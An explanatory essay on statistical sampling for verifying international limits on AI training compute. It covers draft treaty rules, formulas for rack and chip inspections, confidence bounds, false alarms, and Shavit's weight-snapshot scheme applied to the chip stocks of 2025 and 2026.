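# Sampling-based inspection for verifying compute restrictions across many sites

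## What would be inspected, and what a sample is meant to show

A compute restriction limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train an AI system. A strict version forbids every training run above the limit, while a milder one requires a licence for large runs and leaves small ones alone. Inspectors could plausibly enforce either kind, because the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips that fill buildings, draw a great deal of power and run for months. An inspectorate would keep a register of where the chips are and compare it with what it finds on site. No such inspectorate appears to be operating today.

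Checking every chip would repeatedly interrupt the operator (the company or state that runs the chips) and bring outsiders close to trade secrets. A rough cost estimate in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) assumes that examining a single chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. If a modest number of random checks gives a good chance of catching a cheat, the inspectorate can leave most chips alone. It is still unclear how small a violation such a sample could catch, and whether a run of clean inspections could ever justify the statement that nobody is training without a licence.

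Suppose the register lists 100,000 racks (the cabinets that hold servers in a data centre), each with the computing capacity of 72 NVIDIA H100 chips, or 72 H100-equivalents. Suppose also that the rule forbids any training run above 10^25 FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the approximate scale of the most powerful systems of 2024.

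### A draft rule

The most detailed draft of a possible rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out, article by article, a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the limit in the invented example and somewhat less than developers used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025. Post-training, which the draft defines to include any further training of a model that predates the treaty, would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Developers would face no restrictions below 10^22 FLOP.

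A developer must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve it in writing. (The commentary printed with the article contradicts it, describing these runs as needing a report but no approval.) The researchers call their numbers best guesses.

A ceiling on FLOP needs a companion rule about hardware, because inspectors can find chips more easily than they can detect computation. The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, if the chips are in one place, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building qualify, and so would every rack in the invented example. All such clusters must be in declared facilities and listed on a register that gives the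 location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. States have 120 days to compile the register and must update it at least every 90 days.

The limit of 16 H100s for an unregistered cluster follows from the compute ceiling. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their theoretical speed, would need 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

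The same arithmetic gives the threshold capacity in the invented example, which is the least capacity that could carry out a prohibited run in a stated time. One rack would need about four and a half years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Eighteen racks, or 0.018% of the register, would need about 90 days if linking them does not slow them down. Finishing in a month would take 54 racks, and finishing in a year would take only five. The size of a violation is therefore undefined until the rule-makers decide how long a run they are worried about.

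The MIRI draft requires each state to accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every declared cluster, rather than relying on sampling to check what the chips do. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and heat measurements, devices on the chips, and repeat runs of workloads the operator has declared. If these give too little assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. The draft also forbids states from spreading chips across too many places to monitor. The treaty's technical body chooses the methods, so it could still include random sampling.

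Proponents want this strictness because they think even one successful attempt to build superintelligence would be fatal, and a sample can always miss a violation. Someone who expects the threat of discovery to deter most cheats, or who fears a single illegal run less, can accept that risk in return for fewer and less intrusive inspections.

Governments have not come close to either version. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By November, their plans included exchanging practices for testing models and setting up a channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). That month, the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in military decisions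 that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). President Trump also told a summit in Shenzhen that month that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*). None of these reports mentions a limit on training compute or inspections of data centres.

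### Drawing chips at random

Baker's 2023 study is the natural counterpart to the MIRI draft because it relies heavily on random sampling. He asked which methods of nuclear inspection would carry over to AI chips, and sketched a system in which every advanced chip has a unique identifier and every state reports where its chips are. Inspectors pick a random set of identifiers from a data centre's declared list. The operator has to produce those chips, and the inspectors confirm that each is present and has not been tampered with. They also count the chips in the server rooms and read some identifiers there, to check for undeclared chips hidden among the declared ones.

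Baker wants inspections to come at short notice and at random times, so that the operator cannot prepare a cover-up. He would also require a facility to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. Otherwise, an operator asked to produce a chip could always claim to have just shipped it. Baker offers the scheme to show that known methods could work, and he explicitly does not recommend it as policy. He says sampling finds violations quickly if there are many non-compliant chips and the compliant ones do not vastly outnumber them. A case with 18 non-compliant racks in 100,000 does not fit that condition well.

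The sampling unit, meaning the item inspectors select and check as a whole, could be a site, a rack or a single chip. Visiting a site lets inspectors look for hidden rooms and compare the power supply with the declared equipment, but one site may hold a thousand times as many chips as another, so the number of sites is a poor measure of capacity. Racks are more alike, and inspectors can find them on a floor plan. Sampling single chips is the most fine-grained option but requires the most handling.

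The choice between sampling chips and sampling racks affects how much work inspectors must do for a given chance of detection. If an operator has used 18 whole racks for a prohibited run, then 0.018% of the racks and 0.018% of the chips are non-compliant. A thousand chips drawn individually from the 7.2 million on the register are as likely to include a non-compliant one as a thousand racks are, and inspectors handle far fewer chips. If the operator has instead tampered with only one chip in each of many racks, drawing a rack and examining every chip in it is much more likely to find a tampered chip than drawing a single chip.

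Inspectors can try to establish that a unit is where the operator declared it, that it is intact, and that its records show only permitted work. Location is the easiest to confirm, by checking the serial number. Tampering takes more skill to detect, because a capable state may alter a chip in ways that leave little trace. The records matter most for a limit on training, since a rack used in an illegal run in March may be processing customers' queries by June, in its declared place, with its seals unbroken and no visible sign of the run. Wasil and colleagues therefore think that data-centre inspections could detect unauthorised training only if the chips keep logs of their activity, which would probably require new rules about hardware.

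Inspectors can sample a non-compliant rack and still miss the violation. The check sensitivity is the probability that they recognise a non-compliant unit when they inspect it. For chips that keep logs, it depends on whether the operator can forge the log.

### Two questions about one sample

Suppose the inspectorate draws 1,000 of the 100,000 racks at random, its checks never fail, and it finds no violations. People arguing about such a result in public tend to confuse two questions: how likely was the sample to catch a violation of a given size, and how large a share of the racks could still be in violation?

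The detection probability is the chance that an inspection catches a violation, and the inspectorate can calculate it before visiting any racks. For a prohibited run that occupied 18 racks, the formula Baker uses to set sample sizes gives a detection probability of about one in six. The non-detection probability, written β, is therefore about five in six. If the checks identify only half of the sampled racks that were used for the run, the detection probability drops to about 9%.

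The answer to the question about the remaining share is an upper confidence bound, which is the largest non-compliant share still compatible with the clean sample at a stated confidence, usually 95%. Here it is 0.3%, or about 300 racks. If 300 racks were non-compliant, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, so a larger number is hard to reconcile with the clean result, while a smaller number is compatible with it. "At least 99.7% of racks comply" is therefore a fair reading of this sample, but it offers little reassurance to anyone concerned about a single prohibited run, because 300 racks are enough for sixteen such runs at once.

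Neither figure is the probability that the operator is honest, which also depends on what the inspectorate believed beforehand. If it thought there was a 10% chance of an 18-rack violation and otherwise no violation, the clean sample should lower that chance only to about 8.5%.

The example also shows why the inspectorate has to fix the size of the violation before it draws the sample. The same thousand sampled racks give a 95% chance of detection if the violation involves 300 racks, but a one-in-six chance if it involves 18. An official who picks the size of the violation after the inspections can claim almost any level of assurance from them. The inspectorate should take that size from the rule, as the threshold capacity for the shortest or longest run that the parties care about, and then use it to calculate the sample size.

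The calculation assumes that inspectors select racks at random, so that every rack has the same chance of selection and the operator cannot predict which ones they will choose. If the inspectors always visit the newest halls, or let the operator suggest convenient racks, the operator can run the forbidden job elsewhere, and the detection probability may fall to zero however many racks they check. A secret but habitual pattern is little better once the operator has observed it for a few years.

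### Declared and undeclared uses

A sample of any size can show only what the check was designed to test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification between declared and undeclared uses of computing power. For a declared use, the inspectorate must confirm that the operator did what it reported and that the reported activity complies with the rule. An operator might breach the first requirement by reporting a large training run as a series of customer queries, or the second by truthfully reporting a run for which it has no licence.

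Inspectors need a different search to find undeclared uses. A prohibited run may use registered chips during hours the operator has not accounted for, or it may use a cluster the operator never declared, which could be in a separate building or in a back room of a known data centre.

Randomly sampling racks helps with some of these tasks more than others. If the logs are trustworthy, inspectors can use it to test declarations and look for unexplained hours. Baker and colleagues also suggest random inspections to check that operators have not disabled security features on their chips, unless the chips are tamper-proof. But an operator who wants to cheat will look for the task at which the inspectorate is weakest, so the whole system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. The exception is an operator who splits the violation, with a few unaccounted-for racks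 in a declared hall and a few more in a hidden one. The paper's remedy is a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for each task. In the invented example, inspectors would then have to look for nine racks instead of 18, which would require about twice as large a sample for the same chance of success.

Hidden chips are the hardest to detect by sampling. If a registered rack is missing from its declared place, a sample may reveal this and prompt a search, but a rack that was never registered cannot be selected. To find unregistered chips, Baker turns to satellite images, records of equipment purchases, tips from insiders and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a place because they suspect it.

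## How sample size and confidence bounds are calculated

The number of racks to inspect, n, depends on N, the number of racks on the register; D, the number of non-compliant racks the inspectorate wants to be able to catch; and β, the non-detection probability it accepts, often 5%. The simplest model treats all racks as alike, although real sites differ greatly in size. The inspectorate chooses β as a matter of policy, but must calculate D from the training limit.

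### From a training limit to a number of racks

Suppose a prohibited run of 10^25 FLOP takes 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, but training uses only 40% of this capacity because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. One chip performs about 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so the run needs about 9,650 chips, or 134 racks of 72 chips each.

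Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, a run of about the same length needs 54 racks, because each chip does about two and a half times as much work. An inspectorate that believes operators can train this efficiently should set D at 54 and will need a sample about two and a half times as large. The calculations below use D = 134.

Election auditors set D in a similar way. In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest calculate how many precincts a fraudster must corrupt to change the result. If the winner's margin is 1% across 400 equal precincts, and the fraudster is willing to change at most a fifth of the votes in any precinct, he must corrupt ten. They assume that he will corrupt no more than ten, because every additional precinct makes discovery more likely. An operator planning a prohibited run has the same reason to use as few racks as possible,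 so D should be the threshold capacity, measured in racks.

### The chance of missing every non-compliant rack

Inspectors draw n racks at random and never draw the same rack twice. The first draw misses the violation with probability (N − D)/N. If it does miss, there is one compliant rack fewer in the pool, so the second draw misses with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that all n draws miss is the product of these fractions:

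β = (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

The hypergeometric model gives the probability that a random sample of n racks, drawn without replacement from a total of N, includes none of the D racks that violate the restrictions. A computer can try successive values of n until this probability falls to 5%. With N = 100,000 and D = 134, this happens at n = 2,210.

A shorter formula comes from looking at the same event from the other side. If the sample misses the violation, all D non-compliant racks must be among the N − n racks that the inspectors left alone. The first of them escapes with probability 1 − n/N. The next has a slightly lower chance, because the first has already taken one of the uninspected places. Ignoring that small difference gives β ≈ (1 − n/N)^D, which rearranges to:

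n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

In the example, 0.05^(1/134) is 0.97789, so the inspectorate must check 2.211% of the register, or 2,211 racks. The shortcut slightly overstates the chance of a miss, so it never gives too small a sample. Aslam and colleagues improve it by replacing N with N − (D − 1)/2, which brings the answer back to 2,210. They prove that their version never exceeds the exact answer by more than three units at any confidence up to 99.75%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1982) gives both forms in its manual for nuclear inspectors. In *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) criticise the inspectors' continued use of the simpler form because it overestimates the sample size needed.

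The binomial model, which is simpler still, assumes that inspectors return each rack to the pool before drawing the next, so every draw has the same probability of missing the violation and β = (1 − D/N)^n. It gives 2,235 racks in the example. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard for checking shipments for pests, accepts this model if the sample is less than 5% of the whole. Above 5%, the error grows. For a violation of 18 racks, the binomial model gives about 16,640 inspections when 15,330 are enough. For a single bad unit among 10,000, it gives nearly 30,000 draws, about three times the number of units.

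These formulas hold wherever the non-compliant racks are, provided that inspectors draw racks individually from the entire register. An operator would probably put all 134 together because they have to exchange data quickly, but this would not help the operator avoid detection. It would help a great deal if inspectors drew whole halls to reduce travel. Suppose the register consists of 1,000 halls with 100 racks each, and the run occupies parts of two halls. Checking every rack in 22 randomly chosen halls takes 2,200 inspections, almost the same number as before, but has only about a 4% chance of including either of the two halls.

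### Why the size of the violation matters so much

For a population of 10,000 units, the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of detecting a violation rises steeply when fewer units are bad. IPPC's tables give 294 inspections if 100 units are bad and 2,588 if ten are. If only one is bad, inspectors need to check 9,500, because a sample that covers 95% of the units has a 95% chance of including any particular one.

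Population size affects the required sample size much less if the violation is a fixed share of the population. To detect a 1% share, IPPC's tables require 294 inspections in a population of 10,000 and 298 in a population of 100,000. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, a set of calculations for the nuclear stores at Los Alamos, shows that 99 items are enough to detect a 3% share in a population of either 15,000 or ten million.

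A limit on training fixes the number of racks in a violation, D, rather than their share of the total. A run that needs 134 racks still needs 134 after the world's stock of chips has doubled. The fraction of racks to inspect, n/N, equals 1 − β^(1/D), which does not depend on N. For D = 134, the inspectorate must check about 2.2% of the register whatever its length, so its workload grows in proportion to the stock of chips. If D stays at 100 while the population grows from 10,000 to 100,000, the sample in IPPC's tables grows from 294 to 2,950.

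Aslam and colleagues warn against writing a fixed audit percentage into election law, because the right percentage depends on how many precincts it would take to change the result. By their rule of thumb, a 1% audit has a 95% chance of detecting a problem only if at least 300 units are bad. In the running example, a 1% sample would catch the 134-rack run about 74% of the time. A fixed percentage in a compute law would also soon be out of date if better chips or software let operators complete the run with fewer racks.

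Higher confidence also requires more inspections, though less steeply. For the 134-rack run, 516 inspections give a 50% chance of detection, 1,703 give 90%, and 3,377 give 99%.

The length of the run changes the picture most:

| Length of the run | Racks needed | Racks to inspect in one round for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 134 | 2,210 |
| 90 days | 45 | 6,440 |
| One year | 11 | 23,840 |

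A year-long run gives the inspectorate a year to find it, so the last row is less prohibitive than it looks. Suppose the inspectorate draws a fresh sample of 2,210 racks every month and can recognise a participating rack at any point in the run. Each of the 11 racks is then exposed to 12 draws instead of one, and the chance of catching at least one of them during the year is again about 95%. Using fewer racks for longer barely helps the operator evade regular monthly rounds, because the number of racks multiplied by the number of months stays the same. However, the inspectorate may not discover the run until most of the training is complete. An operator with 400 racks to spare would do better to compress the run into ten days, because it could then fall entirely between two rounds and be detectable only from the logs.

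### What a clean sample leaves open

After a clean round, the same equation gives the upper confidence bound, because the inspectorate now knows n and can solve for D.

Suppose 300 inspections find no violations. Under the binomial model, the largest share of violating sites, p, compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p is 0.994%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, small values of p are close to 3/n, where n is the number of inspections. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 1% here. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. They limit the rule to samples of more than 30. After ten clean trials, it gives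 30%, while the binomial answer is 26%.

The IAEA manual adjusts the bound for a population of known size:

U = (1 − β^(1/n)) × (N − (n − 1)/2)

The inspectorate inspected 300 of 100,000 racks and found nothing, so U is about 992. That many racks could perform more than 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so the inspectorate could not rule out a run seven times the limit. Its sample had only a one-in-three chance of catching a run at the limit. If it had inspected 2,210 racks and found nothing, the bound would have been just under 134, because that sample size was chosen to exclude 134 at 95% confidence.

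No practical sample brings the bound to zero. To rule out even one non-compliant rack with 95% confidence, inspectors would have to check 95,000 of the 100,000. Many countries tolerate no quarantine pests in plant shipments, but IPPC likewise notes that finding none in a sample does not prove that the shipment has none.

Adding upper bounds together is also misleading, because the sum is too high. If the register covers ten regions of 10,000 racks each, and inspectors draw 300 racks from each region and find no violations, the bound for each region is about 98 racks and the ten bounds add up to about 980. But the inspectors have checked 3,000 racks altogether, and if 980 racks were in violation, they would almost certainly have found at least one. The correct bound for all ten regions combined is also about 98. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns generally of this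 effect in medicine, where the rule of three gives pessimistic estimates and the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several of them.

### When one rack fails the inspection

If one of the 300 sampled racks is non-compliant, the upper bound is the non-compliant share at which the chance of finding at most one such rack in the sample falls to 5%. That share is about 1.6%, or some 1,570 racks. The IAEA manual offers an approximation that inspectors can work out on a pocket calculator, which gives a slightly higher bound of 1.7%.

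A share of 1.6% is the worst case compatible with the sample, but the discovery is much more useful as a lead than as a basis for estimating that share. A rack that took part in a large run exchanged data with other racks, so inspectors can stop sampling that hall at random and trace the rack's connections instead.

Commercial inspectors often draw a second sample before deciding whether to reject a batch. In the two-stage plans of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), they accept the batch if the first sample is clean, reject it if there are many failures, and take another sample if there are only a few, then decide on the combined total. This approach works when the buyer can accept a small share of faulty goods, but it does not suit a ban on training runs, because one confirmed rack from a prohibited run proves the breach, however many clean racks a second sample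 adds.

Repeating a sample until the result is clean makes inspectors more likely to miss non-compliance. IPPC forbids them to repeat a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different outcome. If 134 racks are non-compliant, each sample of 2,210 racks has a 5% chance of including none of them. After 14 draws, at least one sample is more likely than not to have come back clean.

### Checks that miss violations and checks that raise false alarms

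If the check sensitivity is s, inspectors catch any given non-compliant rack with probability s × n/N, and the formula becomes:

n = (N/s)(1 − β^(1/D))

With s = 0.8, the sample rises from 2,210 to about 2,760 racks. IPPC reaches the same figure by multiplying D by the sensitivity, rounding the result down to 107, and using that in place of D in the ordinary formula.

This correction assumes that each check fails independently, as when a tired inspector overlooks a broken seal. Forged logs can violate that assumption, because a way of falsifying activity records that inspectors cannot detect will work on every rack they draw. If there is a 20% chance that the operator has found such a method, the detection probability cannot exceed 80%, even if inspectors examine all 100,000 racks. If the chance is only 2%, a sample of about 2,570 racks restores 95% detection.

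Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty with measuring instruments. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann cautiously assume that an instrument's error is the same for every item. A larger sample then helps only if the instrument's chance of detecting the missing material is above the detection goal. They recommend a coarse measurement on many items and increasingly precise ones on smaller samples. For chips, the inspectorate might compare power records with declared work on thousands of racks and take a few dozen chips away for laboratory examination. But the laboratory sample has to be large enough to catch violations that the coarser checks can't. If only laboratory examination can reveal a forged log, a few dozen chips give little chance of catching a run that used 134 racks.

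Checks can also produce false alarms, which lead to accusations against honest operators. Suppose one compliant rack in a thousand looks suspicious, perhaps because a technician replaced a part and forgot to record it. In a round of 2,210 inspections, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^2210, or 89%.

Such frequent alarms are weak evidence of a violation. If 134 racks are non-compliant, the chance of at least one alarm, true or false, is about 99%, compared with 89% if none are. An alarm should therefore raise a prior estimate of a 20% chance of such a violation to only about 22%. The inspectorate needs a second, independent test to distinguish forgotten paperwork from tampering before it announces anything. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% per round, the whole procedure, including the second test, must misclassify fewer than one compliant rack in 43,000.

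A stricter definition of a failure reduces false alarms but makes real violations easier to hide. The IAEA manual advises inspectors to treat a discrepancy as a defect only if it exceeds four standard deviations of the measurement error. Chance alone produces a discrepancy that large fewer than seven times in 100,000, so 2,210 measurements would lead to a false alarm in at most about 14% of rounds. But an operator who knows the threshold can keep his falsifications just below it. Aslam and colleagues describe the same problem in elections. Machine and hand counts typically differed by 0.5% to 1% in the New Hampshire recounts they cite, so fraud on that scale might pass as ordinary error.

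### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of compliance

A 95% confidence level describes how the sampling method performs over many uses, not the chance that an operator with a clean sample is obeying the rule. ISO defines the coverage probability of a confidence interval as the chance that the interval, which varies from sample to sample, contains the true value. If the inspectorate examined a hundred registers that each concealed 134 non-compliant racks, it would detect the violation in about 95 of the registers.

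A 95% confidence level is not the probability that an operator who passes inspection is complying. Suppose every operator in the world is cheating on the scale the sample was sized to detect. About one in 20 will still pass, and all of those will be guilty. If no operator is cheating, they will all pass. The sample size and the reported 95% confidence are the same in both cases.

Bayes' rule combines the result of the sample with the prior probability, which is the probability of a violation that the inspectorate estimated before the inspection. Suppose the inspectorate estimated a 20% probability that 134 racks are non-compliant and an 80% probability that none are. If the sample has a 5% chance of missing the violation, the probability that there is a violation and the sample misses it is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. The probability that there is no violation is 0.80. A clean sample therefore lowers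 the probability of a violation from 20% to 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2%.

The same clean sample leaves a 4.8% chance of a violation if the prior probability was 50%, and a 31% chance if it was 90%. Two governments that disagree about an operator's honesty can therefore accept the same inspection report and still disagree. If their priors were 20% and 50%, they would disagree by less than before.

The calculation also depends on the kind of violation a government suspects. If the 20% prior is for a year-long run on 11 racks, one clean round of 2,210 inspections lowers it only to about 16%. The government can therefore be nearly certain that no 30-day run is in progress and still worry about a slower one.

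Some analysts try to avoid choosing a prior by using one meant to express no opinion. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that several such priors exist and can lead to conflicting conclusions when a sample contains no events. After 300 clean racks, a prior that treats every possible share as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 330 non-compliant racks among those not inspected. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives about 166. The paper recommends an explicit prior based on all the available information. It also warns that a cautious 95% bound can lead to bad decisions when someone later uses it as an estimate. For example, a planner who treats the bound of 992 racks after 300 clean ones as the likely number of violations could spend most of the budget on a problem that probably does not exist.

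The weakness of this advice is that states will argue about the prior. A treaty can specify D, β and the formula in advance, and any party can check the arithmetic. But a treaty can hardly specify the probability that one of its members is cheating. It seems better for the joint inspectorate to report the detection probability and for each government to apply its own prior.

Prior trust could also determine how many racks to inspect. ISO's plans let the inspector choose a low, middle or high level of trust, and higher trust leads to smaller samples. In the running example, bringing the probability of a 134-rack violation below 1% takes a clean sample of about 1,220 racks if the prior probability was 5%, 2,360 if it was 20%, and 3,370 if it was 50%. ISO expects organisations to improve in order to earn lighter inspection. But a state planning a single prohibited run may respond differently,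 by behaving well for several years to earn the smaller sample and then starting the run.

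## Published calculations of how many AI chips to inspect

The general formulas work for any check that can tell a compliant chip from a non-compliant one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed such a check for AI chips and calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. This calculation appears to be the most detailed of its kind yet published. The Chinchilla in the title is a language model whose training took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP.

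### What the chips record

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large model has too many weights for one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of them and updates it at every step. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in software, pause at random moments and save a snapshot of these weights. The operator stores the snapshot, and the chip keeps only a hash, a short code computed from the snapshot that in practice no other weights would produce. The moments must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model's weights just before each snapshot.

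Inspectors draw serial numbers at random from a directory of chip owners. They either travel to the chips or have the operator ship the servers to a neutral site, with any sensitive storage removed. They confirm each serial number and read the hashes. They also examine the chips for physical tampering, because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its software protections. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would notice.

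Inspectors can't learn about the run from a hash alone, so the operator must also supply the training record behind it: the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. The record goes only to a computer cluster that both sides trust, to protect trade secrets. The cluster repeats a few short segments of the training and compares the results with the intermediate copies. If the record is genuine, it shows how much computation went into the model.

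### The formula, term by term

A training run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, where a is the number of FLOP one chip performs in a day. Shavit assumes that an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day, and that training uses all of this capacity. A run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the limit in the invented example, then needs 314 chips for a year.

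If the operator owns C chips, a randomly drawn chip is in the run with probability H/(aTC). For an operator with 100,000 chips, this is 0.314%.

The chip must also have saved a snapshot. If snapshots occur at random at an average rate of f per day, the chance that a chip saves none in a monitoring period of Tm days is e^(−f·Tm). Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average and a round of inspections every 30 days, so 95% of the chips in the run have saved at least one by the end of the first period. The share rises in later rounds because the hashes stay on the chip, but he cautiously uses the first round's figure throughout. The chance that one draw finds evidence is therefore:

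q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm))

In the example, q is 0.298%. A round of s draws finds nothing with probability (1 − q)^s, which is the binomial model again. The run lasts through T/Tm rounds, and all of them find nothing with probability (1 − q)^(s·T/Tm). If the inspectorate wants a detection probability of p, it sets this expression equal to 1 − p and solves for s:

s = ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q) × Tm/T

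For a 90% chance of detection, the inspectorate must check about 63 chips a month, or 771 a year.

The derivation in Shavit's appendix contains a misprint. It gives the overall detection probability as (1 − p_n)^⌈T/Tm⌉, where p_n is the chance that one round misses the run. That is the chance that every round detects the run, which is close to zero here. The correct expression is 1 − p_n^⌈T/Tm⌉, which the appendix uses in its next step, so the final formula is unaffected. The appendix's last line also has "s ≤" where the main text has "s ≥", but the two are compatible because the inspectorate needs at most the number of samples the formula gives, so drawing at least that many is enough.

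When q is small, the formula has a simpler approximate form:

samples per year ≈ 2.42 × (FLOP that all C chips could perform in a year)/H

The factor 2.42 is 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 0.95, the fraction of chips with a snapshot. At full speed, the operator's 100,000 chips could complete about 319 runs of this size in a year, and 2.42 times 319 is about 772. This result does not depend on the length of the run. The number of chips affects it only through their total capacity, because half as many chips at twice the speed would give the same result.

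The invented register of 100,000 racks holds 7.2 million chips. If chips train at 40% of their capacity and the inspectorate wants 95% detection, Shavit's formula gives about 2,350 chips a month, close to the 2,210 racks calculated earlier. Most of the difference comes from chips that have not yet saved a snapshot.

### The published sample sizes

Shavit applied the formula to several past and projected models, with a 90% chance of catching each run within 30 days of its end. The caption to his results gives T as 30 days, but the formula produces his numbers only if the run lasts 365 days and the monitoring period is 30 days.

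| Model | Training FLOP | H100s needed for one year | Samples a year among 100,000 chips | Samples a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 19 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

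Inspectors check fewer than 1% of the chips each year for a training run near 10^25 FLOP, and about a quarter of them for a run the size of GPT-3.

The 90% chance of detection applies only to runs of at least 2H FLOP. A snapshot saved before the run passes H is not evidence of a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. All the snapshots from the second half of a 2H run are incriminating, but a run slightly over H leaves almost none. With H set at 10^25, an operator could therefore perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with a much smaller risk of discovery. Setting H at half the legal limit extends the 90% to every run over that limit but doubles the sample size.

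Shavit thinks missing a smaller overrun may do little harm, because a model's error falls only slowly as compute increases. This argument is reasonable if the limit is a rough marker for the frontier, but less convincing to someone who chose the limit because they consider anything above it dangerous.

Inspectors may also discover a run after it has finished, when the operator could already have copied the model. To intervene earlier, they have to set H at a smaller fraction of the limit and sample continually.

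One of the appendices overstates what a passed inspection means. It gives the probability that the operator followed the rules as at least 1 − p − δ2, where δ2 allows for errors in checking the training record. With p at 90%, that lower bound would be less than 10%, so in this passage p presumably stands for the chance of missing a violation. Even then, the formula gives only the probability that an inspection would detect a violation, not the probability that the operator followed the rules.

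To estimate the staff for a worldwide system, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take roughly 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four every working day, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit also assumed the rate of 1,000 chips a year, and considers it most plausible if operators bring the chips to a central place. The estimate excludes the people who would maintain the trusted clusters or investigate suspicious records.

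### Using fewer chips, or more

Training on fewer chips for longer does little to help an operator avoid detection. Shavit calculated that the detection probability falls by less than 5% even if the run takes 100 times as long.

Stretching a run lowers the chance of detection most when the original run would have used a large share of the stock. If it would have used 20% of all chips, stretching it indefinitely lowers the chance from 90% to about 87%. For the 314 chips among 100,000, the chance falls by less than 0.05 percentage points. The operator also waits longer for the model, though the inspectorate may wait longer for its evidence. Halfway through the incriminating part of a run, the cumulative chance of detection is about 68%.

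The operator could instead use more chips for a shorter time, hoping that many of them will never save a snapshot. Shavit proves that this cannot reduce the chance of detection. Suppose the incriminating part of a run takes 30 days, and the operator compresses it into ten by using three times as many chips. The share of chips holding a snapshot falls from 95% to 63%, but the number holding one doubles. The expected number of snapshots stays the same because it depends on total chip-days, but with more chips, fewer snapshots are duplicates on the same chip.

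The printed proof omits a logarithm from a derivative, but the correct derivative is still positive, so the theorem holds. The theorem resolves the earlier concern about a run that starts and finishes between two inspections, as long as the hashes survive until the next one.

### The sample for the chip stock of 2026

The world's stock of AI chips has grown substantially since 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. That implies about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during that year.

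Growth has continued. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock has grown at that rate since the end of 2025, it will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. The table below applies Shavit's formula to both figures, with his other assumptions unchanged:

| Size of run (H) | Samples a year, 20 million H100-equivalents | Inspectors | Samples a year, 50 million H100-equivalents | Inspectors |
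|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.53 million | 1,530 | 3.8 million | 3,800 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 153,000 | 153 | 382,000 | 382 |
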